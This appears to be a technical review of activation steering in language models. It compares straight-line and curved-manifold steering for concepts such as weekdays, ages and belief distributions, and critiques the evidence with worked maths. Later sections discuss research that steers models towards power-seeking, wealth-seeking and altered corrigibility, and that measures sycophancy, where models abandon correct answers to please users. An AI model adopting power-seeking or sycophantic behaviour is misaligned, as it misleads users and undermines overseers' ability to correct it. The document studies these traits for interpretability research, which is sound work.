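| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.32 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.73 | 1 | 0 |

Along the straight path from A to D, A is the nearest centroid for the first half and D for the second half. At the midpoint, all four centroids are equally far away. If the model's answer depends on the nearest centroid, the answer switches directly from A to D and skips B and C. Steering along the arc passes through all four in order.

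A path made of three straight segments, from A to B, B to C and C to D, also passes through the intermediate states B and C. It strays from the arc by at most 1 − cos 30°, or 0.134, while a natural cubic spline through the same four points strays by about 0.05. Three ordinary steering vectors, one for each pair of neighbours, may therefore do nearly as well as a fitted curve.

Whether a straight path gets close to an intermediate centroid depends on one angle. Somewhere on the path from A to D, B is nearer than both ends only if the angle at B, between the lines to A and D, is greater than 90 degrees. In terms of distances, the condition is

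‖A − B‖² + ‖B − D‖² < ‖A − D‖²

On a half circle the angle is exactly 90 degrees, which explains the tie at the midpoint. It is wider on a shallower arc and only 60 degrees if the three centroids are equidistant. The rule holds in any number of dimensions, so anyone who has the centroids can check the angle before steering.

### Steering Llama along a curve

Wurgaft and colleagues compared linear steering with steering along a spline in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 49 questions about weekdays, 84 about months, 48 about which letter comes one or two places after another, and 909 about ages. One age question, for example, asks how old Bob is if Alice is 7 and Bob is 5 years older. The answers cover 7 days, 12 months, 24 letters and 91 ages.

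They recorded the activation after layer 28 of 32 at the last token, just before the model answers. They kept 64 principal components and fitted a cubic spline through the centroids of the answers. For weekdays and months, they closed the spline into a loop.

For a path from one centroid h₀ to another h₁, linear steering uses the points

π(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

where t runs from 0 to 1. Steering along the curve interpolates between positions on the spline:

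π(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two centroids along the curve, and s converts a position into an activation. At t = 0.5, the first formula gives the midpoint of the straight line, and the second gives the point on the curve halfway between u₀ and u₁.

Wurgaft and colleagues placed 50 points on each path, inserted each one into the model, and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers. They did this for up to 50 pairs of values per task and averaged the results over 16 prompts.

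Probability moved from each value to the next along the curve, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday, but jumped between non-neighbouring values along the straight line. Near the midpoint of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single value of the concept. These plots are the most direct evidence that linear steering can miss intermediate states.

### The behaviour curve and the energy measure

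To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve, through the model's ordinary outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each value of the concept and one for all other tokens. They averaged the outputs for each correct answer, took the square roots of the averaged probabilities and fitted a spline through the results. Taking square roots makes the straight-line distance between two outputs proportional to their Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

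The energy of a path adds up how far the 50 outputs are from this behaviour curve. For an output p and a point q on the curve, the distance is

D(p, q) = −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

and each output counts with its distance to the nearest q. The sum inside the logarithm is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. For example, an even split between Monday and Friday has a distance of 0.35 from a certain "Monday".

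| Task | Energy, curve | Energy, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 0.93 ± 0.11 |
| Months | 0.36 ± 0.01 | 1.09 ± 0.06 |
| Letters | 2.42 ± 0.07 | 6.95 ± 0.27 |
| Ages | 5.21 ± 0.09 | 13.49 ± 0.29 |

In every task, the straight line has 2.6 to 3 times as much energy as the manifold path, but these figures are sums over 50 points. For weekdays, the average per point is 0.007 on the manifold path and 0.019 on the straight line, which correspond to overlaps of about 99% and 98% with ordinary outputs. For ages, the overlaps are about 90% and 76%. On average, the straight line's outputs for weekdays are close to ordinary ones, although they are probably less so in the middle of the path.

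A path can also have low energy and still skip the intermediate values. Suppose the first 25 points all produce the model's ordinary output for Monday and the other 25 its ordinary output for Friday. Every output lies on the behaviour curve, so the energy is 0, but the model never answers Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. Checking whether the outputs come in order requires looking at the probabilities themselves, because the energy measures only whether the outputs look ordinary.

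### An unequal comparison

The two methods also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. Linear steering replaced all 4,096 numbers with a point between two averages. Steering along the curve replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. Part of the energy gap may therefore come from preserving more of the original activation rather than from following a curve. This is less likely to explain the jumps between non-adjacent values.

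In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) ran both methods inside the same 64 components, using the instruction-tuned version of the model. The energies they report are on a different scale from those of Wurgaft and colleagues.

| Task | Energy, straight line | Energy, curve | Paths ending with the target as top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 29% |
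| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 100% |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 42% |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 100% |

The curve's advantage almost disappears. For weekdays and letters this means little, because most paths did not reach their target. For months and ages every path reached its target, and the straight line had slightly lower energy than the curve. But the target's probability was only 13 to 14%, so the steering was weak in these tasks too.

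Oozeer and colleagues also counted how many intermediate values became the model's top answer somewhere along the path. The curve produced more of them than the straight line for months, letters and ages, including 95% of the intermediate ages. So in a fairer comparison, the curve still produces more intermediate values, but its outputs are no more natural than the straight line's by the energy measure.

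Oozeer and colleagues' method learns which movements of the activation change the output most and looks for the path with the least total change. For weekdays, it produced very natural outputs, with an energy of 0.0085, and visited 63% of the intermediate days, compared with 37% for the spline. For ages, it visited only 14%. Minimising change favours skipping ages, since each intermediate age adds another change in output. The spline's outputs for ages covered over seven times as much distance. Oozeer and colleagues interpret this as overshooting, but a path that produces a different answer every few steps should be long.

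Their method replaces the whole activation, which they acknowledge accounts for part of its strength. They list a comparison of a straight line and a spline in all 4,096 dimensions as a control they have yet to run. Because it would replace the same part of the activation in both cases, this control would show how much of the original energy gap comes from the curve.

### Why a flat circle would not cause the jumps

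The circular arrangement of weekdays does not by itself explain why linear steering skips some of them. On a perfect flat circle, any two days are at most three steps, or 154 degrees, apart. That is less than a half circle, so the lines from an intermediate day to the two endpoints form an angle wider than 90 degrees. A straight path from Monday to Thursday would be nearest to Monday for the first 36% of its length, then to Tuesday until halfway, then to Wednesday until 64%, and finally to Thursday.

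However, seven centroids can occupy six dimensions, and the four beyond the first two components also affect distances. In the made-up example that produced a circle of weekdays, the cosine similarity was 0.6 for days one apart and 0.3 for days two apart. The midpoint between Monday and Wednesday is then at a distance of 0.59 from each of them and 0.67 from Tuesday. So the straight path misses Tuesday, even though a plot of the first two components would show it passing close by.

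The jumps that Wurgaft and colleagues observed fit this picture better than they fit a flat circle. This is an inference, because they did not report the angles between their centroids, and the nearest centroid only roughly predicts a model's answer.

### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also found that distances between values along the activation curve correlated more strongly with distances along the behaviour curve than straight-line distances between the activations did. They describe this as an approximate isometry, meaning that distances along one curve are roughly proportional to distances along the other.

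| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | R², optimised path | R², straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Both curves pass through the same values in the same order, so the distance between two values along either curve grows with the number of steps between them. If the 91 ages formed equidistant clusters in both the activation space and the output space, every step would have the same length within each space. Distances along the two curves would then correlate perfectly, even though the ages would have no inherent order in either space.

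The last two columns come from a reverse test. For each pair of values, Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 target outputs along the behaviour curve, then searched for activations that would produce them. The search started from a straight path and adjusted it within 32 principal components. R² measures how closely a path follows the activation curve.

The search bent the straight path towards the activation curve in all four tasks, without using that curve as a target. This is good evidence that the detour is a property of the model and not only of the spline. But the match for ages is loose, with an R² below 0.5. The test would also succeed if the activations formed separate clusters, because an activation that makes the model answer "Wednesday" should be near the Wednesday cluster. The test therefore shows that steering needs a detour to pass through the intermediate answers, but not that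 there is anything between their clusters.

### Grids and a rolling car

The same team tested two-dimensional concepts that the model could only have learned from the prompt. They assigned unrelated nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a sequence of 2,048 words that moved between neighbouring squares. The activations formed a curved sheet with the grid's layout. Moving along one dimension of a fitted surface changed the row while the column stayed nearly the same, and moving along the other changed the column while the row stayed nearly the same. Linear steering again jumped between the two ends. A 9 × 9 grid wrapped into a cylinder gave similar results.

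The nouns had no such arrangement in the training data, so ordinary co-occurrence cannot explain the sheet. But the squares of a grid are still separate, so to study a concept with real intermediate values, Wurgaft and colleagues used Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must build up momentum to leave a valley. They trained a small network to predict the next video frame and fitted a curve to the network's activations at different positions of the car.

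They then steered from position −0.4 to position 0.4, which is further up the hill, through 20 points. The predicted frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill when they steered along the curve, but when they steered along the straight line, the car was blurred or its position was ambiguous, and then it jumped to its destination. The states between the endpoints clearly exist in this case, and the straight path missed them.

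The numerical results for the car are less convincing than the frames, which come from the network itself. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But the network does not output probabilities for positions, so Wurgaft and colleagues calculated them from the distance between an activation and points on the fitted activation curve. Some of the agreement was therefore built in.

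### No day between Monday and Tuesday

As steering along the curve moves Llama from Monday to Tuesday, probability gradually shifts from "Monday" to "Tuesday", and halfway there it is split between the two. This smooth shift can occur without an intermediate state, because steady movement between two categories also produces it.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Diksha Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined the space between the days by moving the activation of the weekday token around a fitted loop in equal steps. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". When they steered Llama 3.1 8B after layer 2, the output changed very little near each day and rapidly in between. When they steered after layer 28, it changed much more smoothly. They found the same contrast between early and late steering with the questions Wurgaft and colleagues had used.

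These flat stretches occur along the curve itself, with a jump between neighbouring values, as we would expect if the values were separate categories. The next table shows how many times more sensitive the later activations were to a small movement between days than to one at a day.

| Model | Movement along the loop | Movement in any direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
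| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The effect is clear in two models and weak in GPT-2 XL. In Llama, excluding the weekday tokens from the output reduced the effect but did not eliminate it, so the model's vocabulary does not fully explain it.

They also looked for anything that the model might store between the days:

- **Time of day:** In sentences such as "It was 7pm on Monday", the hour moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the loop, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large movement in a direction off the loop changed it by one to two hours.
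- **Uncertainty:** For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations did not spread out between the two days. They stayed in line with one day or the other and moved towards the centre of the loop as the choice became more even. For adjacent days, the two groups were too close to separate cleanly.
- **Ordinary text:** In 32,799 web excerpts that end in a weekday, the activations for each day were widely scattered. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven days together. After the team subtracted this shared shift, seven clusters remained.

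Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts that Engels and colleagues found with phrases such as "very early on Monday", but found no sign that the model uses them to determine the time of day. This result changes how the shifts should be interpreted.

Researchers do not yet know what causes low sensitivity or whether it reliably marks ordinary activations. Another possibility is that the spline strays outside a narrow band of ordinary activations between the days, which would raise sensitivity there. Still, the experiments together are strong evidence that these models store weekdays as seven categories arranged in a circle.

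Steering along the curve can still be useful in that case because, unlike the straight line, the curve passes through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday on the way from Monday to Friday. This only requires the clusters to be in order.

### Beliefs about a mean and a spread

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a concept with intermediate values. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution and examined its probabilities for the next number. The model has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so the whole predicted distribution is visible in one step. After about 100 numbers, its predictions had roughly the same mean and standard deviation as the source distribution.

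With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the centroids for means from 300 to 700, in steps of 50, formed a smooth curve. The centroids for standard deviations from 20 to 200, with the mean fixed at 500, formed another curve. Linear probes classified the nine means with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 did worse and worse on pairs further along the curve, so no single direction distinguished all neighbouring means.

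Sarfati and colleagues then steered from a mean of 300 towards 700 and looked at the output when the mean reached 500. The straight path between the centroids gave a much wider distribution than it should have. A spline through the intermediate centroids kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. They plot these results but do not report the width as a number.

For comparison, an even mixture of the two original distributions would have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of

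√(100² + 200²) ≈ 224

A true intermediate state would have the same mean but a smaller spread, so this experiment is more informative than comparing average scores.

The widening is not an inevitable result of moving in a straight line. The team steered at the last layer, where only a normalisation step and a linear map remain before the token scores. Leaving the normalisation aside, the midpoint between two activations gives the average of their scores. The score for a number x under a normal distribution falls with its squared distance from the mean, and averaging the two squared distances gives

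½[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] = (x − 500)² + 200²

The last term is the same for every x, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. If both outputs were exactly normal, the result would also be normal, with a mean of 500 and the original standard deviation of 100. The model's scores presumably fall off less steeply far from the mean, which would make the averaged distribution wider. The failure therefore depends both on the bend in the curve and on how the remaining steps turn an activation into an output.

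The model also departs from the curve when it updates its predictions without steering. When the numbers in a list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. The model therefore enters a wide-distribution state when the evidence changes. Steering along the curve is the right choice for changing the mean while keeping the spread constant, but it does not reproduce how the model's predictions change in response to new evidence.

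Two further results show the limits of a pair of one-dimensional curves. Sarfati and colleagues tried a path based on the directions of their probes, but it kept the standard deviation steady only for means between 300 and 500. They also tried to predict the centroids for new combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding movements along the two curves, but the predictions missed the true centroids, so the two properties do not simply add up. The experiment covers only numbers, and Sarfati and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to ordinary language.

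### The missing baseline

Wurgaft and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues, and Sarfati and colleagues all compared a curve with a single straight line. None reported a path of short straight segments between neighbouring centroids. Their results show that passing through the intermediate centroids matters, but without that baseline they don't show that the path between them has to be smooth.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the closest experiment, which steers Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19 along straight segments between consecutive centroids for temperature, age, years, colours and days. The temperature centroids come from prompts such as "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and the experiment tracks the probabilities of seven words from "freezing" to "burning". The description does not compare these straight segments with a spline.

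Straight segments between neighbouring centroids would probably do well. If the weekdays lay on a flat circle, the segments would stray from it by at most about 10% of its radius. The 91 ages are so closely spaced that a segment between two neighbours would differ little from a spline. A smooth curve should matter most when the centroids are few and far apart and the model uses the space between them, as it might for four historical eras.

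Using segments would still require knowing the concept in advance. In all these experiments, researchers supplied the value that each prompt represents. For letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues also supplied the order. For weekdays and months, they read the order from each centroid's angle in a two-dimensional projection, but chose in advance to close the curve into a loop. Oozeer and colleagues consider this need for prior knowledge the main obstacle to wider use, because many concepts have no agreed list of values or obvious order.

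A further limitation is that Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation at the position where the model gives its answer with a point from the path, so the original question had little influence on the result. A steering vector normally shifts an activation and leaves the rest of its content in place. The segment experiment, however, used shifts, and so did Gupta and colleagues, who added the difference between a point on the loop and the centroid of the day in the prompt. Both kinds of path can therefore be applied as a series of shifts. But all these experiments on language models measured only the next token, and Wurgaft and colleagues list longer outputs and more abstract concepts, such as refusal and sycophancy, as open problems.

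### When one direction is enough

Steering with a single direction fails most clearly when the states form a closed loop. If the weekdays lie on a flat circle, no fixed vector can move every day forward by one. The vector that turns Monday into Tuesday has nearly the opposite effect on the other side of the circle, where adding it to Friday gives a point closest to Thursday.

On an open curve, the error of a straight path depends on the distance between the endpoints as well as the bend. A short piece of a smooth curve with length ℓ and radius of curvature R strays from a straight line by about ℓ²/(8R), so halving the length reduces the error to a quarter. *PersonaManifold* (2026) uses a ratio much like tortuosity to predict when steering along a curve will help. If the ratio is close to 1, the straight and curved paths nearly coincide. A high ratio is harder to interpret because it can also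 come from noise. The angle at each intermediate centroid is a more direct test of whether the straight path will pass near it.

The output also has to depend on the route. Suppose Wurgaft and colleagues had asked Llama only whether the day falls on a weekend. The correct answer is "no" for every day from Monday to Thursday, so a path that skips Tuesday and Wednesday could look as good as one that visits them. One direction may be enough for someone who only wants to reach the endpoint, or to make a model more or less patient.

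These conditions help explain why the results for weekdays and time horizons seem to disagree. Weekdays form a loop, and the output gave a separate probability for each day, so a skipped day was visible. Time horizons have two ends, and Gupta and Shenk measured only the probability that the horizon is long, which cannot reveal a skipped month or decade. They found the two paths nearly tied in most comparisons.

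The two studies also used the energy measure, which does not account for skipped values. A fairer comparison would steer from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years" in a model that must choose among all ten horizons, and count how many of the eight in between become the model's top answer. The comparison would test the straight line, the spline and the nine short segments, replacing the same part of the activation each time.

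## Steering behaviours and traits along curves

Weekdays and ages come with a list of values, so researchers can compute a centroid for each value and fit a curve through the centroids. Traits such as honesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) have no such list, and there is no agreed example of an answer that is 40% sycophantic. Wurgaft and colleagues tested only simple domains and left concepts of this kind as an open question.

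Sycophancy may not be a single quantity. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) cites an expert survey that treats it as a loose group of distinct behaviours. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the steering vectors for sycophancy about facts and about opinions had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in a Gemma model but −0.11 in a Llama model. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that the modes of sycophancy share one dominant axis, so a single vector can change how sycophantic a model is but not which mode of sycophancy it shows.

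### Distance along the data

In *Curveball Steering* (March 2026), Raval, Song and colleagues steered eight traits along curves in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct, without using intermediate values. They tested four with multiple-choice questions: power-seeking, wealth-seeking, self-awareness (the model correctly describes itself as an AI) and corrigibility (it accepts correction and shutdown). The other four were tones of writing, such as rudeness.

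For each tone, a language model wrote pairs of answers, one scoring 5 to 20 out of 100 for the tone and the other 90 to 100. The data therefore contain no mildly rude answers, for example, and don't determine where a path between the two extremes should run.

To test whether the activations lie in a flat space, Raval and colleagues trained several autoencoders, networks that compress an activation into a short code z and reconstruct it. If J describes how the reconstruction changes with the code, a small step dz moves the reconstruction by a distance of

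√(dzᵀ JᵀJ dz)

They searched for the shortest path between two codes by this measure, and divided its length by the straight distance between the codes:

R = d_path(z₁, z₂) / ‖z₁ − z₂‖

They did this for 500 random pairs of activations per multiple-choice trait. Many ratios were well above 1, which they take as evidence that the space is not flat. They also report that distortion differs between traits, for example between corrigibility and power-seeking, but they do not rank the traits.

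The conclusion does not follow, because the path length is measured between activations and the straight distance is measured between codes. If the reconstruction doubled every distance in the code, R would be 2 even in a flat space. Dividing by the straight distance between the reconstructed activations would avoid this.

Two other things could raise the ratio. The measure lengthens paths through regions where the autoencoders disagree, which could include an empty gap between two clusters. The random pairs also differ in topic, so any real bend could come from topic rather than the trait.

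### Steering in kernel coordinates

Curveball steering uses kernel principal component analysis, which replaces the dot product of two activations with

k(x, y) = (x · y + c)^p

where p is 2 or 3 and c is a constant. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with p = 2 and c = 0. Then k(x, y) is the ordinary dot product of the vectors

(x₁², √2 x₁x₂, x₂²) and (y₁², √2 y₁y₂, y₂²)

The method is ordinary principal component analysis on products of the original numbers. A straight path in these new coordinates usually corresponds to a curved path through the activations.

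Raval and colleagues keep 20 components. They compute the centroids of the low-trait and high-trait answers in these coordinates and take the direction s from one to the other, scaled to length 1. For each new token, they convert the current activation h, move it along s and convert it back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αs) + [h − φ⁻¹(φ(h))]

Here φ converts an activation into the 20 coordinates, φ⁻¹ converts the coordinates back into an activation, and α is the steering strength. The part in square brackets restores whatever the 20 coordinates leave out.

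The conversion back can only be approximate. In the two-number example, (1, 0) becomes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1) becomes (0, 0, 1). Their midpoint, (0.5, 0, 0.5), matches no activation, because x₁ and x₂ would both have to be non-zero while their product was zero. The path an activation takes therefore depends on the approximation as well as the data.

### Gains over straight steering

The table shows each method's largest gain. For the first four traits, the gain is the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer that fits the trait. For the tones, it is the increase in a score out of 100 from a language model judge.

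| Trait | Llama, straight | Llama, Curveball | Phi, straight | Phi, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

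Curveball did better in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. For tones, straight steering did better in four comparisons and Curveball in three, with one tie. Phi's average gains of 100 points for rudeness and sadness mean that every answer scored 0 before steering and 100 after it.

Raval and colleagues attribute the gains to curvature, partly because of a test on artificial data. They placed two groups of points on a sphere and varied its curvature κ from 0.1 to 20. The two methods performed similarly when κ was below 2, but when κ was above 10, Curveball's points stayed about three times closer to the data. However, the sphere's radius was 10/κ, so it shrank from 100 to 0.5 while the range of steering strengths stayed the same. A step that suits a large sphere overshoots a small one, but it would also overshoot a small flat patch. In this test, φ⁻¹ was a weighted average of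 the training points, so Curveball could hardly overshoot.

They also found that different starting activations need different steering directions, and that these directions form clusters. The clusters were clearer for the multiple-choice traits than for the tones, which matches the pattern of gains. But the answer letters might explain the clusters. Let t be the change due to the trait and l the change from answer A to answer B. The step from the answer without the trait to the answer with it is t + l if the answer with the trait is B, and t − l if it is A. Because the order of the answers was random, these steps would form two clusters even if the trait were a single direction.

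### Disagreement between training pairs

Ordinary steering vectors work on some prompts and backfire on others. In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, released publicly in 2026), Braun studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Each vector was the average of 250 differences between the activations for opposite answers to the same question. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the test questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

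Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences for a behaviour have the same length, their average cosine similarity with the vector is the vector's length divided by their length. A typical difference is then about 60 degrees from the vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than 75 degrees for the least steerable.

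Steering was also more reliable when the activations for the two answers formed well-separated groups along the vector. As with the short and long time horizons, the training data contained only the two extremes, so the gap between the groups is not evidence for a categorical code.

Braun suspects that the unreliable behaviours have non-linear representations, but acknowledges that the evidence is correlational. A weak straight direction would give the same result. In the example with answer letters, if l is perpendicular to t, every difference is 63 degrees from t when l is twice as long as t, and 76 degrees when it is four times as long. The trait's direction is straight in both cases, so low agreement between training pairs implies that a linear approximation is imperfect, but not that the representation is curved.

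Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven kinds, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, but none of the seven kinds was clearly best, and steering still had the opposite of the intended effect on 29 to 43% of test questions.

### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why steering is unreliable while still representing every concept as a straight direction. They drop only the assumption that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions, since a model has more concepts than dimensions.

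For each prompt, they take the difference between its activation and the activation for the same prompt with an added instruction to include the concept. This difference is the axis of a cylinder. A steering vector averaged over many prompts will not match the axis exactly, so it also has a component in the plane perpendicular to the axis. This component helps bring out the concept when it points into some sectors of the plane, and strengthens competing concepts when it points into others.

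The axis alone is not enough to identify which sectors help. For example, the difference (1, 1) could combine one unit each of two concepts with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), or come entirely from a third concept that points diagonally. The same steering vector can therefore have different effects on two prompts with identical axes.

Gao and colleagues tested 100 concepts, mainly in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. They gradually removed the perpendicular part of each steering vector. When they kept more of it, the concept appeared at lower steering strengths, but the text also degraded at lower strengths. They also checked whether prompts with similar axes needed similar steering strengths and found almost no correlation (−0.034).

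The first result supports the idea that the perpendicular part matters. The missing correlation is weaker evidence, because prompts can differ in how likely the concept was initially. In the log-odds account of Bigelow and colleagues, a prompt where the concept starts out less likely needs more steering. A straight direction and different starting points are enough to explain this, without a cylinder.

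Under the hypothesis, a concept is still a straight direction. The cylinder in its name describes how an imperfect steering vector acts on one prompt, not how the concept's values are arranged.

### Direction and length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates the two effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using data on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. Linear probes worked almost as well when all activations had the same length, while probes that used only the length performed close to chance. Direction therefore carries nearly all the information about these traits.

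They then steered with the formula

h′ = β‖h‖(γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

where s is the trait's direction, v is the direction of the rest of the activation, γ sets how closely the result points along s, and β sets its length. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity on ordinary text by a factor of about 1.8. The scores for the traits changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that strong steering at a fixed length leaves too little room for other information. The formula supports this. At γ = 0.7, the part along v is only 71% of the original length when β = 1, but 86% when β = 1.2. Ordinary addition leaves that part unchanged, but reaching the same angle from an activation perpendicular to s makes the whole activation 40% longer.

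With β = 1, increasing γ moves an activation along an arc. The path is curved even though the trait has a single fixed direction, so a curved steering method can work well even if the trait is not stored along a curve.

### Comparing straight and curved steering fairly

Unlike a straight vector, Curveball can move each activation in a different direction and by a different distance. Raval and colleagues also chose the kernel's settings separately for each model, trait and layer. This extra flexibility may improve results by correcting for answer letters, topics or different starting points, or just by keeping activations closer to their normal range.

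The most direct control would be to run the same procedure with p = 1, which makes the kernel linear, while keeping the 20 components, the conversion back and the restored remainder. If most of the gain remains, it does not come from the curve. A straight vector that stops at the high-trait centroid would also be a useful baseline, since it cannot overshoot either.

A fair comparison also requires the methods to steer equally strongly. A strength of 10 in activation space is not equivalent to a strength of 10 in kernel coordinates, so the comparison should match the average distance or angle that each method moves the activations. Aparin and Gaintseva matched their methods by average angle, while Raval and colleagues report each method's best result from a range of strengths. Straight steering barely affected Phi's multiple-choice answers, but without matching, it is hard to tell whether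 the direction was wrong or the push was too weak.

Fluency should be equal too, because damage to the model can look like a change in a trait. The order of the multiple-choice answers was random, so a broken model that always answers "A" would pick the intended answer half the time. If the model picked it only 10% of the time before steering, the damage would count as a gain of 40 points. Damage cannot explain the gain of 93.4 points for corrigibility in Phi, but it could account for some of the smaller gains. Comparing trait scores at the same perplexity would reduce this risk.

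### Middling behaviour or a mixture of extremes

To show that a trait is graded, researchers need evidence that medium steering produces medium behaviour, such as mildly rude answers instead of a mixture of polite and very rude ones. Even if the curved method did better in a fair comparison, that result alone would not show this.

Many common measures cannot distinguish graded behaviour from categorical behaviour. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) measures sycophancy as the share of correct answers that a model abandons after a user objects, so each answer counts as either sycophantic or not. Gao and colleagues likewise had a judge label each output as normal, related to the concept or corrupted, with no label for a weak presence of the concept.

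In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, the rate of sycophancy changed almost linearly with steering strength in most cases. The trait may still not be graded, because the overall rate would also change linearly if the model switched abruptly from one answer to the other on each question, with the switching points spread evenly across the range of strengths. A steady trend can also be limited to part of the range. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), sycophancy fell as steering increased to the chosen strength, but did not change in one direction over the full range.

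Averages of graded scores are ambiguous too. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) used steering to lower the average sycophancy score on 64 questions from 80.2 to 38.7. An average close to 38.7 would also result if 23 answers scored 90 and 41 scored 10, even though none of them would be moderately sycophantic.

The spread of the scores helps to distinguish the two cases. For scores between 0 and 100 with average m, the variance can be at most m(100 − m), which happens when every score is 0 or 100. Dividing the actual variance by this maximum gives

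D = variance / (m(100 − m))

D is 0 if all answers have the same score and 1 if they are all at the extremes. It is 0.62 in the example with 23 and 41 answers, but would be at most about 0.04 if every answer scored between 30 and 50.

Researchers should calculate D from many answers to the same question, since the effect of steering may vary between questions. They should also read the answers, because a judge might give a score of 50 to one that alternates between compliments and insults.

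A direct test would start with graded examples. Raval and colleagues' procedure for writing extreme answers could also produce moderately rude ones, and human raters could check that the answers are in the right order of rudeness. The angle at the centroid of the middle answers would show whether a straight path between the extremes passes near it. Steering towards that centroid along a straight line, two straight segments and a curve would show which path produces mildly rude text. Honesty would be harder to test, because raters would first have to agree on whether a vague answer, a half-truth or an omission counts as the middle of the scale.
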